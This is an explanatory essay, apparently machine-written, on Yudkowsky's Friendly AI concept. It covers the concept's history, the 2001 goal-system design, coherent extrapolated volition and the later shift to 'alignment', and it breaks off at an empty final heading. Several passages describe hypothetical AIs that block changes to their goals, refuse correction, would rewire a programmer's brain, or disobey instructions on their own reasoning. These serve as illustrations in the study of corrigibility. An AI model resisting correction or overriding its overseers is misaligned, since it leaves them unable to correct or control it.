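# Friendly AI: Yudkowsky's concept and its application to advisory systems

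## Where the term Friendly AI came from and which systems it covered

The term Friendly AI refers to artificial intelligence whose designers built its goals so that it benefits people and does not harm them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, brought the term into use in 2000 and 2001 at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He had in mind machines that make plans and act on them, possibly with far more than human intelligence. Much AI instead answers a question, predicts an outcome or recommends a course of action, and a person then decides what to do. Yudkowsky only briefly addressed whether the idea also applies to such systems in 2001, and later writers have disagreed about it.

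An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) explains goals by starting with a thermostat, which steers a house towards 73 degrees by turning on the air conditioning at 74 and the heat at 72. The thermostat has no picture of the house, whereas a mind with goals, on Yudkowsky's account, has one picture of the world as it is and another of the world as desired. It picks the action whose predicted result best matches the desired world. The goal system is the part of an AI that represents what the AI is trying to bring about and ranks actions accordingly. Yudkowsky called a goal that the AI holds for its own sake a supergoal. A subgoal matters only as a step towards something else, as when someone puts a dry sponge in water to get a wet sponge.

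An advisory system gives answers, predictions or recommendations, and a person decides whether to act on them. This description covers a route planner, which handles only roads and travel times, and a present-day chatbot, which will discuss a rash, a contract or a marriage with anyone. It also covers a hypothetical adviser that understands the world, including its user, far better than the user does. A claim that holds for the route planner may well fail for the hypothetical adviser, so it matters which system a writer had in mind.

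### The first uses, 1999 to 2001

Yudkowsky was not at first worried about the problem he later named. In March 1999 he wrote that superhuman AIs need not turn out any more hostile than superhuman humans, and added: "I really don't think we can afford to be choosy." Den Otter (1999) quoted these words in a reply, *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, and insisted that people must be choosy, and that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity (the arrival of minds beyond the human level) until he could "transcend himself". In May 2000 Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, announced a long document on how to build a "seed" AI, one that improves its own design. Friendly AI began as a side project to that document.

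The phrase "friendly AI" appears in lower case in a message sent on 5 September 2000 to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would transform the human condition. Earlier uses may exist, and the thread's title already put the two words close together. Another member had suggested that the institute would work on control mechanisms that could "put down" a superintelligence that went wrong. In *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, Yudkowsky (2000) objected to the word "control". He wrote that a slavemaster controls a human whose mind is already full of conflicting desires, and that the builder of an AI is not in that position. He also claimed that nobody can build a friendly AI without being a friend of the AI, using "friendly" more literally than he would a year later.

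Nine days later, Yudkowsky was capitalizing the term. In *Re: Goals was: Transparency and IP*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that he was confident he could create "a Friendly AI" and conceded that he ought to drop his other work and write a web page about it. By late October he had given a talk on the subject at a Foresight Institute gathering, with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in the audience. As Yudkowsky (2000) paraphrased it in *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, Minsky worried that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach Conjecture might wipe everyone out to prevent interference with its work. Yudkowsky thought Minsky had not got very far. (His own text of the following year uses an almost identical example, with the Riemann Hypothesis in place of Goldbach, as a standard case of a subgoal overriding a supergoal.) In November, Yudkowsky (2000) admitted in *Re: AI safeguards* that he had been "somewhat cavalier"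 about the issue, mostly because he had assumed by default that morality was objective. Presumably he thought a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is right by itself.

On 18 April 2001, Yudkowsky released a draft for comment in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001). The draft, which had begun as a side project, ran to 740 kilobytes, compared with 360 for the rest of the document it belonged to. He said it had taken eight months because of its length. A short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), appeared on the website KurzweilAI.net on 3 May. Version 1.0 of the full text followed on 15 June as *Creating Friendly AI*, by then a separate work of nearly book length. The theory was therefore published in 2001, the date usually given, but the phrase is some months older.

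### The definition of June 2001

Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions in Artificial Intelligence systems". He applied the term to every AI capable enough to make "real-world plans in pursuit of goals", with no upper limit on capability. He expected some of these systems to become far more capable very quickly by improving themselves. He therefore ruled out any solution that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because it might work well only until the AI outgrew it.

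The 2001 text defines benefit and harm in deliberately rough terms. A Friendly AI does what people ask as long as that hurts nobody else, and it does not cause involuntary pain, death or alteration. Yudkowsky relied on nearly everybody agreeing about the extreme cases. He guessed that at least 95 per cent of people would call it unFriendly to exterminate humanity in order to solve the Riemann Hypothesis. The finer details depend on the AI's role. A perfectly Friendly AI asked to run a city's traffic should do whatever is perfectly Friendly for a traffic controller, and the same AI in charge of all the matter in a solar system should do what is perfectly Friendly in that role. Yudkowsky did not discuss advisers there, but the same reasoning could apply to them, and nothing in the passage rules it out.

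The capital F marks a technical term. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" for the field of study, for an AI designed to be Friendly, and for an AI that is actually Friendly at the moment. None of these senses refers to a pleasant manner. He made the contrast himself when he wrote about Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that modified its own rules of thumb. If Eurisko had suddenly become superintelligent, he wrote, nothing in its design would have made it "friendly, much less Friendly". A 2013 copy of Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* still explained that an AI earns the label by being useful and safe, even if nobody would call it friendly in everyday speech.

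Nor did the term tell designers to copy human friendship. Yudkowsky chose it to describe outward behaviour that a person would roughly call friendly, and he left open what inner machinery might produce that behaviour, so that several rival design methods could shelter under one name. He had a reason for avoiding the human model. Human friendship rests on instincts that took evolution millions of years to assemble, and such things do not turn up in source code unasked, any more than pizzas grow on palm trees. Some human machinery is worth duplicating, according to *What is Friendly AI?*, some of it is not, and some needs duplicating "but differently". A designer who reasons from friendship between people will expect kindnesses that nobody programmed and guard against grudges that nobody programmed either. (Some philosophers have since taken the phrase in its everyday sense and asked whether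 an AI should imitate a friend. Their question is a different one.)

Yudkowsky defined the term by behaviour, but he devoted most of the book to the goal system because he thought a mind could behave coherently in new situations only by predicting the results of its actions and choosing among them. He wrote that always taking the first option in alphabetical order would have been an entirely acceptable design if it could have produced stable Friendly behaviour. So a system with no goals of its own could satisfy the behavioural half of the definition, though it would still fall below the minimum set by the other half.

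### Tools and minds

The institute did not believe that any program of its day had reached that floor. *What is Friendly AI?* describes all AIs at the time as tools that made no independent decisions that could harm or benefit people. It uses the colour of the sky to illustrate the difference between a tool-level AI and a mind. A tool-level AI stores the bare fact that the sky is blue, and if the fact is wrong, the programmers change the entry, perhaps while the program is off. A mind would treat the typed words "the sky is blue" as evidence, and its confidence in the belief would depend on how likely it thought the programmer was to know about the sky. If the programmer adds the next day that the sky is purple at night, the mind can revise its belief for the right reason, because it can trace the belief to the programmer's earlier statement. The institute wanted a Friendly AI to be able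 to do the same with its goals.

Tools also lack any purpose of their own. A toaster burns bread as readily as it toasts it, and people can use a tool for whatever they like, whereas a mind can originate actions. In the questions and answers at the end of his book, Yudkowsky wrote, "A Friendly AI isn't a tool." He meant that a Friendly AI would be a mind of at least human level, independent of its makers, that would refuse a request from its programmers if it would refuse the same request from anyone else.

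A route planner is plainly a tool by this test. A present-day chatbot is harder to place. It can take a correction in mid-conversation and give a reason for the change, which looks like the mind in the example, but its developers still alter the program from outside when they want to change its lasting habits. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) did not foresee a system that combines fluent talk about reasons with this kind of outside adjustment, and its two categories do not settle how to classify one.

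The 2001 passage closest to describing an advisory system concerns business software. Yudkowsky wrote that a company selling AI products needs only as much Friendliness as suits the product's current and expected intelligence, its ability to improve itself, and its computing power. The company may even object to a very cautious morality in tool-level products, since "one doesn't want the data-mining system arguing with the CEO" that the firm should avoid layoffs in case they turn out to be unFriendly. Yudkowsky presented this objection as something a company might think, and he did not dispute it. The data-mining system is advisory in the ordinary sense because it finds patterns and the chief executive decides.

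But the data miner faces such light requirements because it is a tool, not because it only advises. In September 2000 a correspondent, Hal Finney, made a similar point about tools. He wrote that long before any superintelligence there would be a "smart coding aid", which people would have to direct because it could no more choose its own goals than existing programs could. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, agreed with a single "Yes." But he thought that confining a highly intelligent AI to words would help very little. In the book he assumed that an unFriendly AI of more than human intelligence would probably count as "a total loss for humanity" even in a locked basement with no internet connection and nothing but a text terminal. He did not argue for this assumption there, so it is weak evidence that confinement fails, but it shows that he thought a sufficiently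 intelligent machine needed Friendliness as much as any other, even if it could only converse.

### When each safeguard becomes necessary

Yudkowsky tried to specify which safeguards belong at which points in the wide range of possible systems between the data miner and the machine in the basement. He based the thresholds on what an AI can think or do about its own goals.

Yudkowsky placed one threshold at the point where an AI could resist a change to its supergoals, or could work out that allowing the change would defeat them. By then, he held, the AI must treat its supergoals as uncertain estimates of something outside itself, and the programmers' statements as evidence about what that something is. He called this external reference semantics, and he thought developers could already add it to any existing AI with explicitly represented goals. Once the AI's decisions begin to depend on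 why the programmers' statements count as evidence, it also needs some grasp of the principles behind their moral judgements, so that it can notice their mistakes ("shaper/anchor semantics"). A later threshold comes when the AI can conceive of a philosophical crisis and such a crisis would do damage. The AI must then be able to regard its own code and goal structure as products of a process that may have gone wrong ("causal validity semantics"). Developers cannot add this ability to just any AI, because it requires one that knows it has source code and where the code came from. An AI with any real general intelligence needs all of these, complete and tested.

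Yudkowsky recommended different safety margins for different kinds of developer. A company that seriously believed its project might surpass human intelligence should build each structural feature one stage before it became necessary, and should supply the tenth of the moral content that would achieve nine tenths of the effect. A non-profit such as the Singularity Institute, which was deliberately trying to create a self-improving AI, should work two or more stages ahead and give the AI as much Friendliness as it could usefully represent. For an ordinary commercial system, the main aim was "forwards compatibility", so that developers would not have to replace the goal system later. He did not think any given commercial product was likely to threaten humanity, "certainly not as of April 2001".

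Yudkowsky proposed a cruder device, an improvement counter, for primitive programs that modify themselves. If a program that normally makes 1,000 small improvements to itself a day suddenly makes 50,000 within 24 hours, the counter should stop it and page the programmers. He wanted the check to run at every improvement, since "a lot can happen in an hour". He then refined the scheme so that the program merely stops improving itself at 50,000 unreviewed improvements, and saves its state and shuts down only if the count reaches 51,000. He called this a makeshift, but it was more than Eurisko had. He wrote that Eurisko's only protection was that an explosive rise in its intelligence was in fact impossible.

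These thresholds all depend on a system's abilities, not on how many people rely on it or for what. A narrow program that cannot represent its own goals and never changes its own code meets none of them, even if a whole profession follows its recommendations. This was a reasonable way to sort systems for someone who feared a machine acting on its own initiative, but it leaves out the harm a tool can do through people who believe its recommendations.

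### Why he designed for the strongest case

Yudkowsky used a toll bridge to explain his priorities. Someone forecasting the bridge's revenue is being conservative if he assumes half as many drivers as expected, but the engineer is being conservative if she assumes ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Forecasters of AI usually assume, like the revenue forecaster, that progress will be slow, that the AI will need human cooperation to survive, and that somebody can always pull the plug. He thought a designer of Friendly AI should instead assume that the AI will go from modest ability to superintelligence in weeks or hours, that it will control advanced nanotechnology and need no one's help, and that the programmers will get no second try. Just as a bridge built for tanks can carry a minivan, an AI that stays Friendly with that much power will probably stay Friendly in a more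 limited job, such as directing traffic.

He supported this with a calculation. An AI controlling traffic would be responsible for a few million lives, and a superintelligence for billions. By strict arithmetic, then, a 0.1 per cent chance of superintelligence deserves as much weight as a certainty of automated traffic control. Yudkowsky said that he did not apply the arithmetic so strictly himself, and used it only to show that the stakes should count alongside the odds. He also thought that the very fast scenario was the most likely one, but he treated this as a separate argument. In October 2000 he hoped to convince the AI developer Ben Goertzel, who expected slow growth within a human economy, that the fast scenario was more probable, or at least that it made sense to overdesign for it.

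Other people found the exercise premature. The novelist Damien Broderick suggested that mainstream AI researchers would see it as a horse-and-buggy designer fitting a windshield to withstand the sound barrier, though he added that this was not his own view. In *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky (2000) replied with the idea of a horse and buggy that improves itself, an ability missing from the comparison. *What is Friendly AI?* gives a more practical answer by comparing the problem to the Y2K bug. Four-digit years cost almost nothing if programmers plan for them at the start and a great deal if they have to add them afterwards. The same document records the institute's belief that true AI was possible within ten years, which it called "confessedly unconservative".

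The bridge analogy is a good argument for a designer building towards superintelligence. It is a weaker guide to smaller systems because it assumes that extra strength does them no harm. A bridge built to hold tanks is no worse for minivans, but a data miner that lectures the chief executive is worse at its job, as Yudkowsky had conceded. Some of what makes a powerful AI safe can therefore make a tool less useful. He recommended overdesign "especially when it costs very little", which may not be the case for an advisory tool.

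### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

Within two years the term had critics outside the institute. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, objected that the institute's analysis overlooked the part politics must play in creating safe AI. Yudkowsky (2004) changed his account of what a Friendly AI should aim at in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposing roughly that it pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought longer, where their wishes agree. The institute's definition also changed. SIAI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines "Friendly AI" as AI whose benevolent motivations are "reliably stable under self-improvement". The 2001 definition concerned the actions of systems that plan, while this one concerns the motives of systems that rewrite themselves, so it is even further from covering a program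 that only answers questions.

The name "Friendly AI" had become an embarrassment by the time MIRI was looking for a wider audience. According to *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"*, it sounded "a bit whimsical for a serious research program" and might suggest that MIRI was trying to build C-3PO, the robot from *Star Wars*. Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalls in *When was the term AI alignment coined* that the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed "alignment" to MIRI in 2014, and that MIRI dropped "value" from Russell's "value alignment" so that people would not mistake teaching an AI human values for the whole problem. MIRI's drafts still used "Friendly AI" in late October of that year but used "aligned AI" four weeks later.

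Others took longer to adopt the new word, "alignment". *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traces its spread from a November 2014 essay by Russell to Yudkowsky in 2015 and then to the researcher Paul Christiano, who used it in 2016 but still preferred "AI control", the word Yudkowsky had objected to in 2000. It became popular in 2018, when Rohin Shah adopted it for his newsletter and the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, used it in its name. Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* introduced it to general readers in October 2020.

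The term "Friendly AI" has since largely dropped out of research, and in 2025 and 2026 it is used mostly in histories of the field and by individuals who prefer it. One of them, in a comment on *Alignment and safety part one what is AI safety*, calls this preference an "unpopular opinion" and argues that an ant has no reason to care how well a vastly superior intelligence is aligned with its goals, so long as that intelligence is friendly to ants. The commenter likes that the word "friendly" names a disposition and an active choice to be benevolent. That is closer to the everyday meaning than Yudkowsky's definition, which left open what went on inside the machine.

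## How Yudkowsky thought a Friendly AI would work

Yudkowsky's definition didn't specify how a Friendly AI would work internally, but he had a design in mind. He began by dividing the work into three problems, which he called content, acquisition and structure. Content is the problem of building an AI that makes a particular decision correctly, acquisition is the problem of building one that can learn what is Friendly, and structure is the problem of building one that wants to learn it.

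His example of a traffic controller shows how the three differ. He imagined a planet where the side of the road people drive on is a violent political issue, disputed in the legislature by parties called the Dexters and the Sinisters. Both parties want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side produces them. The controller's choice of left or right is content, and its ability to find out which side is safer is acquisition. Structure determines whether it acts on the answer or keeps to whichever side its programmers happened to name.

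Yudkowsky thought acquisition was probably the hardest of these problems in absolute terms. But an AI intelligent enough to need Friendliness must already be very good at learning, so its builders would have to solve most of that problem anyway. Structure was the only problem specific to Friendly AI. He called content, the part people enjoy arguing about, the icing on the cake. He thought that, given a good enough structure, someone with no theory of ethics could answer the AI's questions on gut instinct and might still produce the same AI as an expert would (he stressed the "might").

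He ranked the problems this way because he was nearly certain that the programmers would make mistakes. A list of rules preserves all of those mistakes, but an AI with the goal of learning can repair them. He therefore judged a design by what happens after a programmer gets something wrong.

Yudkowsky illustrated the test with a programmer who tells a powerful AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI takes this to mean that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. With the crudest design, it refuses to be corrected, because a corrected AI would make fewer copies. If the programmer adds a higher goal, that the programmer should be satisfied with the AI's goals, the AI agrees that the copies were a mistake but prepares to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction. An AI with a better design accepts the correction for the right reason, but it has already transformed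 the American Midwest during the conversation. In the last version, the AI asks first, because it reasons that a ten-second delay does little harm if it is right and prevents a great deal if it is wrong. He proposed three structural devices to get from the crudest version to the last.

### Goals as hypotheses

The AI Yudkowsky described can easily change its subgoals, because the value of each one depends on the probability that it will work. In one of his examples, an event with an 83 per cent chance of bringing about something worth 14.81 is itself worth 12.29. When the prediction changes, so does the value, and the AI has no reason to keep the old one.

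A supergoal has no higher goal to correct it. The Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI*, a wiki summary of the book, stresses that Friendliness is the only top-level goal in the design, and that even self-improvement matters to the AI only as a means to it. A mistake in the top-level goal therefore affects everything. Suppose an AI has three supergoals, all held with certainty, and the programmers want to delete one. The AI's future self will pursue all three goals if it blocks the deletion, but only two if it allows it. The AI judges these outcomes by its current goals, so it blocks the change, even if it has no survival instinct or resentment of its makers.

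Yudkowsky's remedy was external reference semantics, which he explained by comparing three ways an AI might understand its goal. If the AI aims at whatever its concept of Friendliness contains, it can succeed easily by rewriting the concept. If it aims at a fixed description of Friendliness, it will protect that description from its own tampering, but also from the programmers' improvements. With external reference semantics, it aims at the thing the description approximates. The description can then be wrong, and what the programmers say is evidence about how to fix it, much as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature.

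*What is Friendly AI?* gives the simplest illustration, in which an AI in a car factory has the supergoal of painting cars green and the factory decides to switch to red. The essay adds that this supergoal is already a mistake, because painting should serve the production of cars, which should serve the people who want cars. The essay gives no figures, so those below are invented to show the mechanism.

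Say the AI gives a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that green is wanted and 0.1 to the hypothesis that red is wanted. It expects to receive the order "red" with probability 0.95 if red really is wanted. If green is wanted, it expects that order with probability only 0.02, since somebody might misspeak or press the wrong key. The order "red" now arrives. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

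P(red wanted, given the order) = (0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.095 / 0.113 ≈ 0.84

A single order raises the probability that red is the wanted colour from 10 per cent to about 84 per cent, so the AI changes the paint. It does this because its goal is to paint cars the colour that is wanted; obedience is not itself a goal.

The AI also has a reason to keep listening before any order arrives. If it ignores its programmers and paints everything green, it has a 90 per cent chance of being right. If it paints red when told to and green otherwise, that chance rises to 97.7 per cent (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.95), so cutting the microphone would make it worse at its own goal. Yudkowsky made the same point with his own figures, in which asking the programmers raises the AI's chance of choosing correctly from 50 to 90 per cent. Being correctable is valuable to the AI because it is uncertain,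 so nobody has to add a separate command to submit to correction.

An AI that is certain of green gives red a probability of zero. Zero multiplied by 0.95 is still zero, so the AI learns nothing about its goal from the order. It may understand that the factory wants red cars, but it also predicts that if it lets the programmers change its goal, its future self will make red cars, which are worthless by its current standard. It therefore counts every correction as a loss. *What is Friendly AI?* points out that an infantlike AI would probably not have much luck resisting its programmers, so the danger comes later. An AI with absolute goals would also try to stop them from fixing the problem by making its goals probabilistic.

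The design also has a weakness, because the AI defers to people only as long as it thinks they probably know better. If it had started out giving red a probability of 0.01, the same order would have raised that only to about 0.32, and the AI would have kept painting cars green because it thought somebody had probably made a mistake. With these invented figures, a single order changes the AI's behaviour only if its prior probability for red is above about 2 per cent.

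Yudkowsky also saw a risk in attaching numbers to goals, calling them probabilities, and letting some event such as a typed message adjust them. He remarked that calling a quantity a probability "doesn't make it one". Unless the programmers defined the system very carefully, he thought, the AI would in effect pursue whatever adjusted the numbers.

He also asked how the AI would estimate the programmers' reliability. At first it can only go by the programmers' own claim that what they tell it is reliable. He accepted this circularity, provided the claim is true, but it limits how much the AI can trust them. Suppose a mature AI reads about human nature on the internet and decides there is at least a 0.2 per cent chance that its makers have badly overrated their own judgement. Their assurances cannot then raise its confidence above 99.8 per cent, because people who overrate themselves would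 give the same assurances. If programmers exaggerate to make a prohibition more effective, the AI will only learn to discount what they say. A deliberate lie is worse, since someone who lies about one thing may also have lied about the methods for detecting lies.

### Learning the reasons behind a judgement

Yudkowsky thought a Friendly AI would have to infer general rules from its programmers' statements about individual cases, because those statements can't cover every case. He imagined programmers telling a traffic AI that vehicle 4,383 should travel at 40 miles per hour, that vehicle 4,384 should too, and so on. Then a falling refrigerator hits all the programmers before they have said anything about vehicle 4,145. He thought the AI would probably settle on 40 for that vehicle, because a general rule explains thousands of identical statements better than coincidence does. A scan of the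 programmers' brains would have shown that they did have a rule in mind.

Shaper/anchor semantics extends this idea from speeds to morals. A shaper is anything that helps to produce a person's moral conclusions, from an explicit principle such as equality to a barely conscious habit of thought. Suppose someone proposes that a Friendly AI should give half weight to the requests of people who have the letter P at a certain place in their surnames. Most listeners will reject this because they can see no reason for it. The proposer then says that such people are responsible for 90 per cent of all mime performances. This claim may be false, but by offering it the proposer concedes that treating a group differently requires some relevant difference in the group. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to learn this principle as well as the conclusion about surnames, because the principle also applies to cases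 that nobody thought to mention.

An AI that knows the reasons for a conclusion can correct it while keeping the values behind it. On the planet of Dexters and Sinisters, for example, a programmer might tell the AI to send cars to the left. The AI works out that she said so because she wants to save lives and believes that driving on the left does so. If accident figures show that driving on the right is safer, the AI can keep her concern for life, correct her belief and send the cars to the right. It would then serve her goal by disobeying her instruction. Whether this makes the design attractive or alarming depends on how often the AI understands people's reasons correctly.

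Programmers can use anchors for reasons they cannot put into words. A programmer who feels sure that something is wrong, but suspects she has not found all the reasons, can mark it as an anchor. If her stated argument later fails, the AI supposes that there may be a good reason nobody has found yet and looks for it, rather than simply dropping the prohibition. Yudkowsky warned programmers not to add anchors freely out of nervousness, since the AI would trace the anchors to the nervousness and weigh them accordingly.

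He expected this kind of learning to reduce differences between teachers. He reasoned that people who have to keep answering "why?" tend to fall back on reasons their listeners share, so two AIs with different teachers should end up agreeing more than their teachers do. This is a hopeful view, since people pressed for reasons sometimes reach first principles they will never agree on instead of common ground. Yudkowsky supported it with a sketch of how humans evolved to argue, not with observations of how arguments end. He admitted that a young AI's guesses about moral philosophy would probably be useless.

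### A design that can doubt itself

An AI could have excellent hypotheses about goals and understand its makers' principles well, yet still have a flaw in its basic design. Causal validity semantics was Yudkowsky's attempt to let it recover from such a flaw. The AI regards itself as the last link in a chain of causes that runs from the programmers' intentions, through their theories and keystrokes, to its own code. It treats anything that entered the chain unintentionally as a possible error.

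Yudkowsky compared flaws in an AI to typing errors. An AI that means to type "friendly" but sees "frq" on the screen should delete the q, unless it has a specific reason to keep it. He put a bit flipped by radiation, a buggy line of code and a badly conceived goal system in the same category, because each comes between what the programmers meant and what the AI does. He proposed using typos to teach the AI this idea. A programmer would type "You have been Fierndly" and then correct herself, giving the AI a small example of the difference between what she meant and what she typed. Later lessons would cover mistakes in her thinking.

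Causal validity semantics rests on the principle that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause. The AI got its purpose from human beings, so if they were badly wrong about that purpose, the AI has grounds to doubt it. The programmers could even tell the AI that giving it causal validity semantics was a mistake, and ideally it would rewrite itself accordingly.

Yudkowsky saw that this principle undermines itself if applied strictly. Every human value can be traced back to chemistry that had no purpose, and so had no validity to pass on. The principle would therefore abolish all values, including whatever made it worth following. He replied with a process he called renormalization, in which the AI uses its whole body of principles to judge each principle and how it came to hold them, and no single principle can serve as its own justification. As he said, reflective people revise their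 views in roughly this way. Renormalization does not guarantee that a mind starting from bad principles will reach good ones, and he did not claim that it does. He was "still slightly shaky" on part of the answer. He also concluded, very tentatively, that an AI with all this structure and enough good content could handle any moral problem a human could.

The self-correction was supposed to end at the book's "actual definition" of Friendliness, which separates what nearly all humans have in common from individual differences in ability and from the beliefs each person acquires. Yudkowsky proposed laying everybody's common human nature on top of everybody else's. Selfish wishes largely cancel, since each person favours a different self, while altruistic wishes reinforce one another, like the light in a laser. He called the result normative altruism. However, he did not want it to settle every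 dispute by averaging the competing claims. If one child claims the whole candy bar and the other proposes half each, giving the first child three quarters is not the fair solution.

### What humanity would want

Three years later, Yudkowsky replaced this definition of the target with coherent extrapolated volition. He explained volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Giving him box A because he asked for it does not help him.

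Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same reasoning to everyone and to much harder questions. The AI is to work out what people would want if they knew more, like the Fred who has looked inside the boxes, if they thought for longer or better, and if they were closer to the people they wish they were. In the essay's example of this last condition, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says this is because Steve hurts others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and if he had less of it he would be horrified at his plan, so Steve's death is not part of his volition. The AI should also imagine people developing together rather than each in isolation.

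The word "coherent" means that the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky named three things that weaken an extrapolated wish. "Spread" means that the result is unpredictable. "Muddle" means that the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. The strength and clarity of a preference count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

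He also wanted the AI to heed a "no" more readily than a "yes". Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. By the time he finished the essay, he had come to think that these weighting rules belonged to a pleasant world that humanity might choose afterwards, and that the starting procedure should include them only if they did not get in the way of a better one.

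Yudkowsky meant to supply only the starting procedure. Coherent extrapolated volition was supposed to find out what people would want to run next, which might be a constitution, another AI or nothing. He therefore refused to start with an AI that grants each person's extrapolated wish. He argued that a collective procedure could decide to hand power to individuals, but separate individual procedures could not rewrite the rules between them, so the programmers would have to get those rules permanently right on the first attempt. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and harmlessly. He also considered a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and give a single yes or no.

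Yudkowsky accepted that the result might be bad. Perhaps only 20 per cent of people care about being nice, and the other 80 per cent, once their wishes were extrapolated, would vote to disenfranchise them. He called this "a real possibility" and declined to rule it out in advance, because programmers who adjust the procedure until it gives the answer they like are substituting their own wishes for humanity's. He was much stricter about people than about machines, writing that a human helper should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people guess badly and are too fond of running other people's lives.

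### Two ways to go wrong, and the trouble with short lists

In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky made an early distinction, which he later formalized, between failing to build the AI one intended and intending the wrong thing. He warned that someone who trains an AI on pictures of smiling people, hoping to make everyone happy, will instead get a solar system covered with tiny molecular smiley faces. Someone who solved all the technical problems but had not thought about what to ask for might get the world of *With Folded Hands*, a science fiction story in which robots protect people from every danger and leave them no liberty.

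In his 2008 book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky divided failures to build a Friendly AI into philosophical and technical ones. A philosophical failure means trying to build the wrong thing, so that even complete success would not help anybody. A technical failure means that the system does not do what its builders intended. He illustrated technical failure with a well-known, possibly apocryphal story about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The network did very well on the army's photographs, but it had learned to recognize the weather, because the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days.

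It is useful to distinguish choosing the wrong goal from failing to convey the right one, because the two need different remedies. More debate about ethics would not have fixed the tank detector, and better engineering would have made the robots of *With Folded Hands* pursue their misguided goal more thoroughly. In practice the two failures can be hard to tell apart, since a builder who equates happiness with smiles has both a poor idea of what to aim at and a poor way of conveying it.

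Yudkowsky argued in 2004 that giving an AI a few good principles, as many people hope to do, could not make it Friendly. He asked readers to suppose that human motivation has some 245 separate components, and that ten commandments somehow transfer the first ten to a machine. The transfer would be a little inaccurate, but the larger problem is that the AI would disregard components 11 to 245. It might keep people from harm at the expense of their freedom because freedom was not on the list. He added that commandments seem adequate to the people who write them only because human listeners fill in the rest without noticing.

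*Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (Yudkowsky, 2011) argues that human values have no short description, so a simple formula will not secure a good future. The paper recommends that an AI learn human values in detail and build on what it learns. In an earlier essay, *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky used boredom to show how much can depend on a single missing value. An AI with nearly every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever.

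This is a strong argument against writing values down, but a much weaker one against learning them. Children learn grammar without being able to state all its rules. However, a machine that has learned human values will not necessarily act on them. An AI might describe what people care about in perfect detail while aiming at something else. In the terms Yudkowsky used in 2001, the problem of acquisition would then be solved, but not the problem of structure.

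### Whether anyone can program what people would want

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) made the case for Friendly AI to a general audience in *Why We Need Friendly AI*. They argued that humans steer the planet's future because they are its most intelligent inhabitants, and that machines will probably take over that position. What happens then will depend on the machines' goals, so people should make sure in advance that those goals are good.

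In *Why Friendly AIs Won't Be That Friendly* (2020), the philosophers Robert James Boyles and Jeremiah Joven Joaquin objected to giving an AI the values that people would have under better conditions. Such values are counterfactual, meaning that they depend on circumstances that do not exist, and Boyles and Joaquin doubted that anyone could program them. They concluded that superintelligent AIs, if they do arrive, will not be all that friendly.

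Machines can handle some counterfactuals. A route planner does so whenever it estimates how long another road would have taken. The claim that Fred would have chosen box B if he had looked inside is also a counterfactual, and it is easy to understand. Yudkowsky wanted an estimate with an honest margin of error, such as that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree, and did not require a perfect simulation of anyone.

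But the objection has real force once the question is harder than the one about the diamond. To say what Fred would want "if he knew more" is not yet to say what he learns first, who teaches it to him, or how long he has to get over the shock. Different courses of education could turn the same man into people who disagree. The essay of 2004 admits as much, conceding that different versions of a better-educated Fred would probably write different AIs. Extra computing power does not help here, because what is missing is a reason to count one of these educated Freds as the one who speaks for him. (An adviser that models its user's ideal judgement faces the same question on a smaller scale.)

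Yudkowsky would reply that the AI should act only on what the different Freds have in common, and otherwise leave things alone. That policy is sensible, and it turns a puzzle about counterfactuals into a question about how much agreement there would be. Nobody knows; the Freds might largely agree about not exterminating everyone and agree on very little else. So Boyles and Joaquin are right that a programmer cannot implement a phrase such as "if we knew more" as it stands, but they have not shown that the proposal is impossible, and their pessimistic conclusion does not follow. The AI in the car factory needs no theory of ideal people to improve its idea of the factory's goals by listening to the people who work there.

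### What he gave up, and the position of 2025

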